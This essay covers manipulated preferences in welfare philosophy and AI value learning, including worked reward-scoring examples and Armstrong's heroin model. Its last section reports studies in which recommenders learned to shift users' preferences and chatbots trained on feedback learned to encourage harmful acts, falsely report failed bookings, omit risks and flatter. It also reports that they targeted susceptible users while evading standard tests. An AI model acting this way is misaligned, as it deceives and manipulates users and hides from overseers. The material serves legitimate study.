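# Manipulated preferences and endorsement: a test for theories of well-being and for value learning

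## What the test is and what it is meant to show

Philosophers who study welfare, or how well a life goes for the person living it, often imagine cases in which something changes what a person wants and the person is later glad of the change. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the same cases to examine systems that learn what people want and act to provide it. In both fields, the cases test the idea that people do well when they get what they prefer.

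In a simple version of the test, Marta is writing a history of her village and expects the book to take another ten years. A friend who thinks the work is wearing her out offers her a drug that would replace her wish to write it with an equally strong wish to keep bees. She refuses because the book matters to her and the thought of no longer caring about it repels her. He puts the drug in her coffee anyway. By the following spring she has given away her notes and keeps four hives, and she is very happy with how she spends her days. When he tells her what he did, she thanks him and turns down his offer of an antidote.

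On a preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, also called desire satisfactionism, a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever she feels or believes. *Desire* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who wants to win an Olympic gold medal and gains nothing, in that respect, from being tricked into believing she has won. Marta wants to keep bees and actually keeps them, so her new life meets the theory's condition.

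Her wish to write the book is one of her original preferences, those she had before the intervention or would have kept without it. Her wish to keep bees is an induced preference, one that the intervention produced. Her thanks are a form of endorsement, which is a person's approval of their own preferences, of their life or of a change in either. (Welfare theorists mostly write of desires, and decision theorists and AI researchers of preferences. Little in these cases turns on the difference, since anyone who desires one thing more strongly than another will, other things equal, also prefer it.)

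### The structure of the cases

The cases share four parts: the preferences before, an intervention, the preferences after, and the approval that follows. The intervention may be a pill, an operation or a long series of conversations with a persuasive machine. Let u₀ stand for the ranking that expresses Marta's original preferences and u₁ for the ranking that expresses her induced ones. Then

u₀(book) > u₀(bees), while u₁(bees) > u₁(book).

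*The Desire Machine*, a manuscript on desire change, explains why the conflict is not specific to this example. People are more likely to bring something about if they still want it. So a future in which someone has lost a desire is usually worse, judged by what they want today, because the thing they want is less likely to happen. Once they have a new desire, the same is true of losing that one.

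So neither ranking can settle which life is better for Marta. Defending the book by her original preferences, or the bees by her induced ones, assumes that those preferences are the ones that count, which is the point in dispute. A general rule that always favors the earlier or the later desires does not help either. *The Desire Machine* argues that if we judge every change by earlier desires, adults made a huge mistake in giving up what they wanted as children. If we judge by later desires, the best desires to acquire are the ones that are easiest to satisfy, and the ideal is a mind that wants whatever happens anyway.

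*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this structure. It represents a person's preferences by a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and allows the function to change, partly under the influence of an AI system. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy, or rule by which the system chooses its actions, earns the highest expected total reward under every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best under all of them, the case can't serve as a test. For example, a smoker who wants to lose the craving, and is glad after treatment to have lost it, favours the treatment at both times.

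### Two ways to satisfy a preference

Preference-satisfaction theories are vulnerable to these cases because a preference and the world can come to match in two ways. Marta can change the world to fit her preference by finishing the book, or her preference can change to fit a life already within reach.

Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change ...*, holds that changing our values to fit the world serves our self-interest just as well as changing the world to fit our values. Suppose that a person would value the new life, while living it, exactly as much as they would have valued the old one. If welfare consists in getting what you want while you still want it, the person would be equally well off in either life, and it is hard to see how self-interest could favour one of them. Heathwood is replying to Dale Dorsey, who holds that we should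 mould the world to our values. Dorsey relies on the case of a pilot who could take a pill instead of pursuing her ambition to be an astronaut. He grants that the pilot would be equally well off in either life, but denies that she has equal prudential reason to choose them. A prudential reason is a reason to act that comes from the agent's own welfare, as opposed to a moral reason.

Heathwood points out that not every preference-satisfaction theory treats the two methods as equal. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, described a view on which a person's future good is what they would desire *now* if they foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of each course open to them. If Marta would still prefer the book after doing this, the book is better for her and the drug harms her. But the answer depends on when the question is asked, and in the spring the same view favours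 the bees. A preference-satisfaction theory has no settled verdict on these cases until its defenders say whether the earlier or the later person's preferences count, and at what time.

Some of the resistance to the second method may come from an old idea about what desires are. Since Elizabeth Anscombe's work on intention, philosophers have contrasted the "direction of fit" of beliefs with that of desires. A belief is correct when it fits the world, whereas a desire, like a command, is satisfied when the world fits it. If that means the world *ought* to fit our desires, then someone who changes their desires to fit the world is changing the wrong thing. This supports the resistance only weakly, because philosophers have not agreed on what the contrast literally means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, and on some readings it concerns only what tends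 to cause what.

### Three questions the cases run together

Most people who hear Marta's story will think that something has gone wrong. That reaction does not yet count against any theory of welfare, because it may concern several different questions: whether life with the bees is better for Marta than life with the book, whether her friend acted wrongly, and whether her thanks are evidence about either.

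Whether an act wrongs someone is a separate question from whether it harms her. A person can condemn the friend for drugging a woman who had refused the drug and still believe that she is now better off. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy revised in March 2026, reports that few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Showing that people benefited does not settle the long dispute over "nudges", which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. Manipulation can also be permissible for reasons unrelated to the target's welfare, as when an interrogator may be justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb.

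A preference-satisfaction theorist can therefore reply that the friend benefited Marta by indefensible means, and that our discomfort concerns the means. We can test this reply with a case in which nobody wrongs Marta, because she mistakes the drug for sugar and stirs it into her own coffee. A theory that counts satisfactions as they occur still implies that she has lost nothing if the two lives satisfy her equally, and that she has gained if her new ambition with the bees is easier to achieve. Anyone who still thinks the accident was bad for her has an objection to the theory itself.

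We usually give weight to the opinion of someone who has lived the life in question, and Marta has kept bees, while her earlier self had only imagined it. But her thanks are evidence that the change was good for her only to the extent that she would have been less likely to give them if it wasn't. The drug makes her want the life she has. If it would have made her grateful whether or not the change was good for her, her gratitude should not change our opinion. She would have thanked her friend just as much for a drug that gave her a passion for counting bricks. *The Desire Machine* makes the same point with an extreme case, a machine that causes people to desire everything that actually happens. These people would certainly judge their lives better than ordinary ones, but their judgement would not make their lives better.

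This argument counts against treating the approval as proof, but it doesn't support the opposite conclusion, because uninformative approval isn't evidence either way. It also assumes that approval is a *sign* of welfare. Some theorists hold that approving of one's life is part of what makes it go well, and they will consider a calculation about evidence irrelevant. Marta's thanks came too late to be consent to the friend's conduct. They may amount to forgiveness, but forgiveness presupposes that the friend did something wrong.

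### Why AI researchers use the same cases

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements and acts to provide it. Designers who try to write down human values by hand are prone to misstate them, so the system learns them from examples of how people behave, as *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) describes. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the prevailing approach to aligning AI with human values, much of this work assumes that a system serving one person should act to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. A designer can adopt that aim without holding any view about welfare, but it has the same form as a preference-satisfaction theory of well-being, with the addition of an agent that acts on it.

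When a philosopher concludes that Marta is better off with her bees, the conclusion is a verdict on one strange event. Now suppose that engineers build a capable system to maximise the satisfaction of her preferences over the next thirty years, counting whatever preferences she has at the time. The philosopher only stipulates that Marta is given the drug, but the system may choose to give it to her because doing so scores highly on its objective, and may do the same to everyone else it serves. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to soothe a user's worries about her health because this satisfies her more than steady encouragement to eat well. She ends up content and endorses the influence. They then ask which of her preferences should have authority, which is also the question in Marta's case.

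Designers cannot leave the question open, as philosophers can, because an objective has to score outcomes by some set of preferences, whether or not anyone chose the set deliberately. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) shows that the difficulty starts even before preferences change. Behaviour results from both what people want and the irrational ways in which they pursue it, and many combinations of the two would produce the same behaviour. Someone who watches a video to the end may have enjoyed it or may have stayed for the cliff-hanger. To tell these apart, designers must add what Gorman and Armstrong call normative assumptions, which partly determine what counts as good for a person, as a theory of welfare does. The inference is also risky because a system that learns what people want learns a good deal about how they react,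 and so about how to manipulate them.

The question also matters to economists. Much of welfare economics takes people's preferences as given to avoid judging how they should live. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that this restraint becomes fragile once AI systems shape the preferences they observe, and that satisfying an induced preference is not the same as flourishing. The first claim is hard to deny, but the second is one of the positions the cases are meant to test, and a defender of preference satisfaction will want an argument for it.

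### Manipulation and its neighbours

As a working definition, manipulation is influence that changes what a person wants by means other than giving them reasons or information to weigh. The drug in the coffee fits this definition, but persuasion does not. If the friend had argued Marta out of writing the book, he would have changed her preferences just as thoroughly, but by giving her reasons she could examine and reject. Education also changes preferences, often more deeply than any single argument, largely by giving people knowledge and the skill to judge with it. Therapy is harder to classify because it may rely on medication or conditioning. It usually differs from the drugging in that the patient asks for the change, so the original preferences favour it.

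The therapy case is already a problem for the definition. In *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, a man called Hansel is too easily distracted at work and undergoes conditioning to give himself the motivation he wishes he had. The conditioning gives him no reasons, yet most people would call his new desire his own. Either the definition needs a clause about consent, or some manipulation is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes two other problem cases. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may work on smokers' feelings without telling them anything new, but few people would call the pictures manipulative. A surgeon who tells patients that 90 per cent survive an operation, without saying that 10 per cent die, gives them accurate information but still steers them.

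Rival definitions also miss clear examples. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging, which is obvious to everyone, and defining it as trickery leaves out plain peer pressure. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the same entry discusses, concludes that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions and is a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that AI researchers also remain divided over how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. One response is to compare a system's effect on people with that of an acceptable alternative. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, suggests a human tutor as the standard in education. This comparison helps only if we already know which of a tutor's influences are acceptable.

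The philosophers' pills also differ in scale from most of the influence that worries AI researchers. Writers on free will use "manipulation" to mean reprogramming a whole mind by extraordinary means, while writers on advertising or medical consent use it to mean flattery, pressure and misdirection. According to the encyclopedia entry, few people have explored how the two are related. Marta's drug works by extraordinary means, but it replaces only one ambition, so its effect is somewhat closer in scale to ordinary manipulation. A persuasive machine would work by ordinary means, one conversation at a time, and anyone who applies a verdict about the pill to the machine needs to argue that this difference does not matter.

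## The main cases, and one of them worked through in numbers

Most people would judge Marta's case differently if she had agreed to the change, or if the drug had given her a passion for something trivial. Four published cases vary these details. In three, all by philosophers, a pill or an operation changes what someone wants. In the fourth, a numerical example from AI research, an AI system changes a man through the material it shows him.

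### Arneson's pill

In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined himself married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. He is offered a pill that will immediately, and at no cost, replace his desires with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These new desires are easy to satisfy, and he is assured that taking the pill will make his life as a whole go better, measured by his own attitudes to it.

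Michael St. Jules retells the case in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, where the pill gives Arneson an obsession with reading science, for which he leaves Sam, his friends and his career. Arneson would have been very happy without the pill. St. Jules rules out some easy ways of rejecting it. Arneson's beliefs afterwards are accurate, and he gains more satisfaction from his new desires than he loses through the frustration of the old ones. St. Jules stipulates that this gain also outweighs any preference Arneson has about his life as a whole and any unspoken wish not to have his desires altered, which a desire theorist might count against the pill. He suggests we could imagine giving similar pills to Sam and the others Arneson leaves behind.

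St. Jules then adds a forced version, in which Arneson refuses the pill but other people can make him take it. St. Jules expects most utilitarians to hold that, in principle, these people should force him, if we ignore effects on others and indirect harms such as the loss of trust. He rejects this conclusion and also denies that the pill would be good for Arneson. In 1982 John Rawls objected to theories that favour such exchanges, because he thought they would make us "bare persons", ready to abandon any attachment for a life with more satisfaction.

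### Faith and the desire machine

Dale Dorsey's case, from *A Theory of Prudence* (2021), is about Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has the skill and training for it. She can take the last set of tests, or she can take a pill that will permanently change what she values, so that she prefers to remain a pilot on Earth. Dorsey and Heathwood both expect her to be equally well off in either life, with no gain from taking the pill. *Hidden Desires*, a defence of the desire-satisfaction theory, uses Faith to illustrate "the problem of prudential neutrality", which concerns what she ought to do for her own sake.

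Compared with Arneson, Faith gives up very little. She loses one ambition and keeps a job she is good at. Heathwood suspects that two features of the story still bias us against the pill. She has held the ambition for a long time, and some philosophers think we have reason to satisfy even our past desires. Being an astronaut also seems a greater achievement than being a pilot, though a purely subjective theory of welfare cannot count that difference.

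The third case takes the change in desires to its limit. In Paul Forrester's *The Desire Machine* (*Analysis*, 2024), neuroscientists perform minor surgery that makes a person want everything that actually happens. When she returns to the ordinary world, nothing frustrates her, but she also sees no reason to change anything and gradually becomes lethargic.

Forrester modelled his machine on Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974), which simulates any experience a person wants. Suppose you want to climb a mountain. In Nozick's machine you would experience reaching the summit, but your desire would remain unsatisfied because you would not have climbed anything. Desire theorists can therefore explain why plugging in would be bad, which hedonists, who equate welfare with pleasure, cannot do. In the desire machine you would stop wanting to climb the mountain and start wanting to be wherever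 you are. Your new desire would really be satisfied, and you would not be deceived about anything. The desire theorist's answer to Nozick does not work here, because it depended on the gap between what people in the machine want and what they actually get. Forrester concludes that hedonism and the desire theory both imply that you should enter, and that both are wrong.

The case has a weakness as a test of welfare. Forrester asks only whether entering would be good for the person, but that person comes out wanting every injustice that occurs. We may recoil because she has become a worse person rather than because she is worse off. St. Jules's version of the pill avoids this problem because wanting to read science is not immoral.

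### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues describe an AI system that interacts with a man called Bob over a series of steps. At each step it can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural outlook. The system should never show him this material if it is judged by his original preferences, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, but should always show it if it is judged by his induced preferences, even if he has stopped being one.

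The cases differ in several ways at once:

| Case | Consent | Who causes the change | Total satisfaction | Do the new objects of desire seem worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arneson's pill | Yes, if he takes it | Arneson | Rises, by stipulation | Yes in Arneson's version; less clearly in St. Jules's |
| The forced version | No | Other people | Rises, by stipulation | Less clearly, since he now loves science |
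| Faith | Yes, if she takes the pill | Faith | Stays equal | Somewhat |
| The desire machine | Yes, if she enters | Neuroscientists, at her request | Rises to the maximum | Yes, since they include every injustice |
| Bob | No; his original preferences oppose it | An AI system | Rises, if we judge each step by his preferences at the time | Yes |

Someone who objects to what happens to Bob may be objecting to the lack of consent, the machine's role or conspiracy theories. Faith's case has fewer of these distractions, but it is also the easiest for a preference-satisfaction theorist to accept, because the theory implies only that she *may* take the pill. Arneson's case is harder for the theorist in the version where he chooses freely and comes to love science, which is a respectable interest. A theory that adds up satisfactions implies that he makes a mistake if he stays with Sam.

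When we speak of "total satisfaction", we also assume that we can compare the satisfaction of the old desires with that of the new ones. If we cannot, neither life is better for Arneson than the other. In a passage that St. Jules quotes, Arneson says that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. So if we deny that the comparison is possible, we avoid concluding that the pill is good for the person who takes it, but that person's welfare also gives us no reason to prevent the accident.

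### A decision process with changing rewards

AI researchers usually model a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The system's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, the reward function can change too. Carroll and colleagues define a DR-MDP by five components, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of mental conditions the person can be in, each with its own reward function. T gives the probability of the next state and of the person's next condition, given the current state, the current condition and the system's action, so an action can change what the person wants. R(θ; s, a, s′) is the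 value, to a person in condition θ, of the system taking action a in state s and the world moving to state s′. Bob's case has one state, two conditions and two actions.

The model also gives a precise meaning to normative ambiguity. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy π maximises

E_π[Σₜ R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

for every θ in Θ. E_π is the expected value when the system follows π, and Θ includes only conditions that the person could reach under some policy. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policy by his original preferences is never to influence him, while the best by his induced preferences is always to do so.

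Writing a single reward function that treats Bob's preferences as one more fact about the world does not avoid the problem, because the designer still has to decide how the reward should depend on them. The most obvious rule is to judge each step by the preferences he has at that step, but it is only one of several. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once a designer has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the problem, provided that its states record everything that has happened so far. Since this is true of any of the rules, it does not help to choose between them.

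The conditions in Θ include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards from human feedback do not separate these cleanly. Bob may want more conspiracy theories only because he now believes the ones he has seen, and Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function. Bob is therefore a less pure example of changed preferences than Arneson, whose beliefs remain accurate.

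### Three scores for the same three steps

Suppose the system interacts with Bob for three steps. Each step in which it influences him is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his induced ones. We can take the value of doing nothing from a second example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. In it, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, to exercise. Each step in which the trainer does nothing is worth +10 by the preferences she has when tired and −100 by those she has once energised. A step without influence is therefore worth +10 by Bob's original preferences and −100 by his induced ones.

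Let θ₀ be Bob's condition at the start, θₜ his condition at step t and θ_H his condition at the end of H steps, with t running from 0 to H − 1. The three scoring rules are:

- **Real-time scoring:** Σₜ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- **Initial scoring:** Σₜ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- **Final scoring:** Σₜ R(θ_H; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If the system influences Bob at every step, he has his original preferences at the first step and a conspiracy theorist's preferences at the next two. Real-time scoring gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Initial scoring uses his original preferences for all three steps and gives −300. Final scoring uses the preferences he ends up with for all three, including the first step, which he disliked at the time, and gives +300. If the system does nothing, Bob's preferences never change and all three rules give 10 + 10 + 10 = 30.

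| What the system does | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influences Bob at every step | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| Never influences him | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Influences him once, then stops | −190 | −80 | −80 |

The last row shows what happens if the system influences Bob at the first step and then leaves him alone. Under real-time scoring, he dislikes the first step (−100), misses the conspiracy theories at the second (−100), and has his original preferences again by the third (+10). Of the eight possible sequences of actions over the three steps, influencing Bob every time scores highest under both real-time and final scoring, and never influencing him scores highest under initial scoring.

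The length of the interaction affects which policy scores higher only under real-time scoring. Over H steps, constant influence scores −100 + 100(H − 1), and doing nothing scores 10H. With two steps, influence scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. With three or more, influence scores higher, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. Final scoring leaves out Bob's first judgement of influence, so it favours influence even when there is only one step.

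Initial scoring protects Bob here only because he starts with his natural outlook. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep influencing him under the same formula. If he recovered and asked it to stop, it would make him a conspiracy theorist again.

### Objections to the numbers

A defender of real-time scoring can reply that the example is no objection to it, because if the numbers are right, Bob gains more than he loses and the system *should* make him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this reply needs two assumptions that philosophers and economists dispute: that we can add up how well someone's life goes from moment to moment, and that a unit of reward means the same to Bob before and after the change.

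The real-time ranking depends on the second assumption. Suppose we halved the scale of the induced preferences, so that each exposure was worth +50 to the conspiracy theorist. Constant influence would then have a real-time score of −100 + 50 + 50 = 0, and doing nothing would score highest, at 30. Final scoring has the same problem, because it compares a total based on Bob's induced preferences with one based on his original preferences. Initial scoring avoids this problem because it uses a single reward function throughout.

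Carroll and colleagues chose numbers that a system might plausibly learn by asking a person in each condition to rate every possible step, rather than taking them from an independent measure of Bob's welfare. They accept that people give such ratings imperfectly.

Another objection is that −100 is too small. If Bob is horrified at the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his rating of the first exposure should reflect all the years he would spend as one. In the three-step case, any rating below −170 would make doing nothing the better choice in real time. Over thirty steps, it would have to be below −2,600. Carroll and colleagues reply that Bob would then be choosing his rating to outweigh his later self's, much as people vote strategically. The conspiracy theorist could raise his own rating in response, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

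This objection is partly right, because people care about what they will come to want as well as what happens to them. Marta, for example, was repelled by the thought of no longer caring about her book. The model's reward functions evaluate actions and states of the world but cannot directly evaluate a change in preferences, so the model can represent Bob's horror only as a low score for the action that would change him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that letting people rate preference changes explicitly might better capture which kinds of influence are legitimate.

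## How a system that learns preferences can come to change them

The policies that supplied Bob with conspiracy theories relied on a model of how his preferences would change. In a 2016 post, *Heroin model*, Stuart Armstrong argued that a system built to treat a person's preferences as a fixed fact, which it can discover but not alter, could still behave exactly as a manipulator would.

### Armstrong's heroin model

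The AI in Armstrong's model can either force heroin on a person (F) or leave the person alone (¬F). The person then responds in one of five ways: strongly seeking out heroin (a++), seeking it out (a+), being indifferent (a0), avoiding it (a−) or strongly avoiding it (a−−). These responses have almost no value in themselves and matter only as evidence of what the person wants. Someone who has had heroin forced on them will desperately seek more, and someone left alone will moderately avoid it.

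The AI's goal is to maximise the person's utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, as a reward function does, but the AI is uncertain which function that is. There are 25 candidates. Five are simple, running from U(++), for a person who strongly wants heroin whatever the AI does, to U(−−), for one who strongly wants to avoid it whatever the AI does. The other twenty are compound, meaning that the preference depends on the AI's action. For example, U(++,−) describes someone who strongly wants heroin if the AI forces it on them but mildly prefers to avoid it if the AI does not.

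Each candidate also scores the AI's two actions. Under U(++,−), forcing heroin on the person scores 2, because they then get something they strongly want. Leaving them alone scores 1, because they then mildly dislike heroin and avoid it.

To learn anything from behaviour, the AI also needs an assumption about how preferences produce actions. Armstrong uses the simplest one, that people are rational. Someone with U(++) always responds with a++, and someone with U(++,−) responds with a++ after F and a− after ¬F.

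| Candidate | Prior probability | Score for F | Score for ¬F | Does it fit how people really behave, if they are rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(−−) | 0.45 | −2 | 2 | No |
| U(−) | 0.45 | −1 | 1 | Only if the AI leaves them alone |
| U(++) | Part of the remaining 0.10 | 2 | −2 | Only if the AI forces heroin on them |
| U(++,−) | Part of the remaining 0.10 | 2 | 1 | Yes, in both cases |

At first the AI's only information is that people generally think heroin is bad, so U(−−) and U(−) each have a prior probability of 0.45. Together they contribute 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) = −1.35 to the expected score for forcing heroin and +1.35 to the expected score for refraining. The other 23 candidates share the remaining probability of 0.1 and give scores between −2 and 2, so they can change either total by at most 0.2. Refraining therefore has the higher expected score, and the AI leaves the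 person alone.

Suppose that the AI learns how people behave before it acts. It can predict that forcing heroin leads to a++ and refraining leads to a−. A rational person with U(−) would never seek heroin, even after a forced dose, and one with U(++) would never avoid it. Only U(++,−) fits both predictions, so its probability rises from a small share to all of it. Forcing heroin scores 2 and refraining scores 1, so the AI forces the drug on the person.

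The AI believes that the person has had the same conditional preference all along, and it never decides to change anyone's preferences. We would say instead that the heroin overwrote what the person wanted. Armstrong expresses this by changing the assumption about behaviour, so that a forced dose leads to a++ with probability 1 whatever the person's utility function. The craving then carries no information about that function. The AI can learn only from what people do when left alone, which is to avoid heroin mildly, so it assigns most of the probability to U(−) and refrains.

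More data can't lead the AI from the first assumption to the second, because any behaviour is consistent with rationality if the utility function is complicated enough. If the addict begs for treatment on Mondays and for heroin on Tuesdays, the AI can add the day of the week to the utility function. Better predictions make the AI behave worse, since it was safe only while it couldn't rule out the simple utility functions. Under the same assumption, it could infer that Marta strongly wants to keep bees if someone drugs her coffee and wants to write her book if nobody does.

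Even the claim that the first assumption is false needs a defence, because it isn't obviously irrational to avoid heroin before becoming addicted and to seek it afterwards. One reader of the post noted that the same pattern of behaviour occurs in harmless cases, such as when an AI gives someone a sock and they then look for another. Nobody would say that the sock had overwritten their values. To treat the cases differently, the designer needs a view about which changes replace a person's preferences and which only give them something new to like.

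### The objection about the missing constant

A commenter on the post objected that the scores of 2 and 1 do not follow from anything the AI observes. If we subtract 1,000 from U(++,−) for every outcome in which the AI forces heroin on the person, forcing scores −998 and refraining still scores 1, so the AI should refrain. The altered function predicts the same behaviour from the person, because they never choose whether the AI drugs them, and once it has, all their options are worse by the same 1,000, which leaves their order unchanged. Since behaviour can't distinguish the two functions, the AI's choice depends on which one its prior gives more weight. The commenter concluded that the model leaves the AI's behaviour undefined and does not show that the AI will manipulate anyone.

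The commenter also suggested a source for the missing evidence. Suppose some event always accompanies the drug, and the person can influence that event. If they try to bring it about, they presumably prefer the outcomes where it happens, and if they try to prevent it, they presumably prefer the outcomes where it doesn't. If they do neither, the AI should treat both sets of outcomes as about equally good and would have no reason to interfere.

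In reply, Armstrong agreed that utility functions need normalising, or putting on a common scale, before they are compared. He left open whether some procedure could normalise the two branches of a compound function. He had first framed the problem in terms of reward signals, with an AI that judges the size of a reward by how hard people pursue it. Such an AI would take a frantic search for heroin as evidence that life is better on the drugged branch. The commenter asked why the search wasn't evidence that going without heroin is terrible, and Armstrong granted that this was a good point.

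They still disagreed about whether the AI makes preferences "easier to satisfy". Armstrong thought it plainly does if it replaces someone's hard-to-satisfy preferences about art and meaning with a single desire for heroin. The commenter answered that addicts might demand twice as much heroin as the AI could supply. Armstrong then argued that the AI could offer an addict heroin for saying that their true reward function is *r*, and that an AI that assumes rationality could obtain support for any *r* this way. The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would fail, as before, because behaviour cannot distinguish *r* from *r* − 1,000.

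The objection shows that an AI of this kind won't necessarily force the drug on people. It doesn't refute Armstrong's point that a system can influence preferences while treating them as fixed, and that no amount of behavioural data will correct it. It also shows that the AI has to compare a life with one set of preferences to a life with another, and that behaviour within each life doesn't supply the comparison. The same problem arose in Bob's case, where halving the scale of his induced preferences reversed the real-time ranking. A designer who never thinks about the constant will still build one in. It would be natural to score "strongly wants it and gets it" as 2 on either branch, and that is enough to produce the bad result.

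Looking at how people respond to the change itself is a sensible improvement. It would have protected Marta, who refused the drug when her friend offered it, but she later refused the antidote as well. If a system began observing her only in the spring, the same test would indicate that she prefers the life with bees.

### Engineered fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong also considered a system with the goal "satisfy human preferences" and the power to change them. One way to write this goal is to tell the system, for every possible utility function *u*, to maximise *u* if the person agrees that it should. The system then does best when the person agrees to whichever function it can score highest on, so it might produce what Armstrong calls an engineered fanatic, a person in whom it has implanted a particular set of values.

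He looked for a way to detect such a system. Suppose it can score 10 on a function that values beekeeping and 8 on one that values writing the book. It then has an incentive to make Marta care about bees. If we double all the numbers in the function for the book, the system can score 16 on it, and its incentive is now to make her care about the book. If the system could not influence Marta, the doubling would make no difference, because the same actions maximise a function whether or not we double it. A person's final values should not depend on an arbitrary choice of units, so if changing the units changes which values the system has an incentive to give her, it has an incentive to manipulate.

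This test fails if the AI turns people into yes-men, who agree to anything it suggests. Whatever the units are, the AI can make Marta a yes-man and then propose bees or books, whichever scores higher. The kind of person it would create no longer depends on the units, so the warning sign disappears, even though Marta has lost more than the fanatic's victim would. People who enter Forrester's desire machine are a more extreme case, since they approve of everything without needing a suggestion.

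### Training on simulated users

Armstrong's systems are idealised reasoners. Researchers have mostly used simulated users to test whether ordinary training produces similar behaviour, partly because nobody can directly observe what a real person prefers and partly because training a manipulative system on people would be unethical.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied recommenders, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show someone. They represented each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle. In each round, the recommender showed a list of items and the user picked one. The user's preferences then moved according to a rule from economics, in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be convenient while keeping some attachment to their present ones.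 All users started at around 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices less random near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users who had moved there.

They compared a short-sighted recommender, which chooses items only to please the user in the current round, with one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They also trained a version of the long-term recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. They gave each recommender a real-time score, an initial score, and a score based on the preferences users would have developed if shown items at random. The random recommendations stand in for the inaction baseline, which is how a person's preferences would have developed had the system done nothing.

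| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those held at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those developed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender moved its users' preferences into one region of the circle and scored best by the preferences they had after the move. Its recommendations were worth about nothing by the users' initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but less far, so a system can shift preferences without planning ahead. The pattern held when the long-term recommender was trained without access to the users, on a model learned from records of their past choices. It then scored 6.40 by the preferences held at the time and −1.24 by the initial ones.

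This experiment shows changed preferences, but in simulated users whose preferences the researchers had designed to be changeable. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive, and that they can't guarantee the same result with real people. The simulation adds to the heroin model by showing that a recommender can learn to change users' preferences without being told to, because doing so increases its reward.

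Two years later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, turned to chatbots. They trained language models, mainly a small version of Meta's Llama 3, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, whose part other language models played. There were 128,000 opening prompts, spread over four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users who strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, gave good ratings to encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
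- In travel bookings, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the chatbot well if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences, and many more users went ahead.
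- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree with the user's views, however extreme.

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about their drug use wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users wanting it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking.

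Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot reason in a private scratchpad before answering. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, much as Marta's friend might have done. The researchers acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer, so we should not read it as a record of the chatbot's motives.

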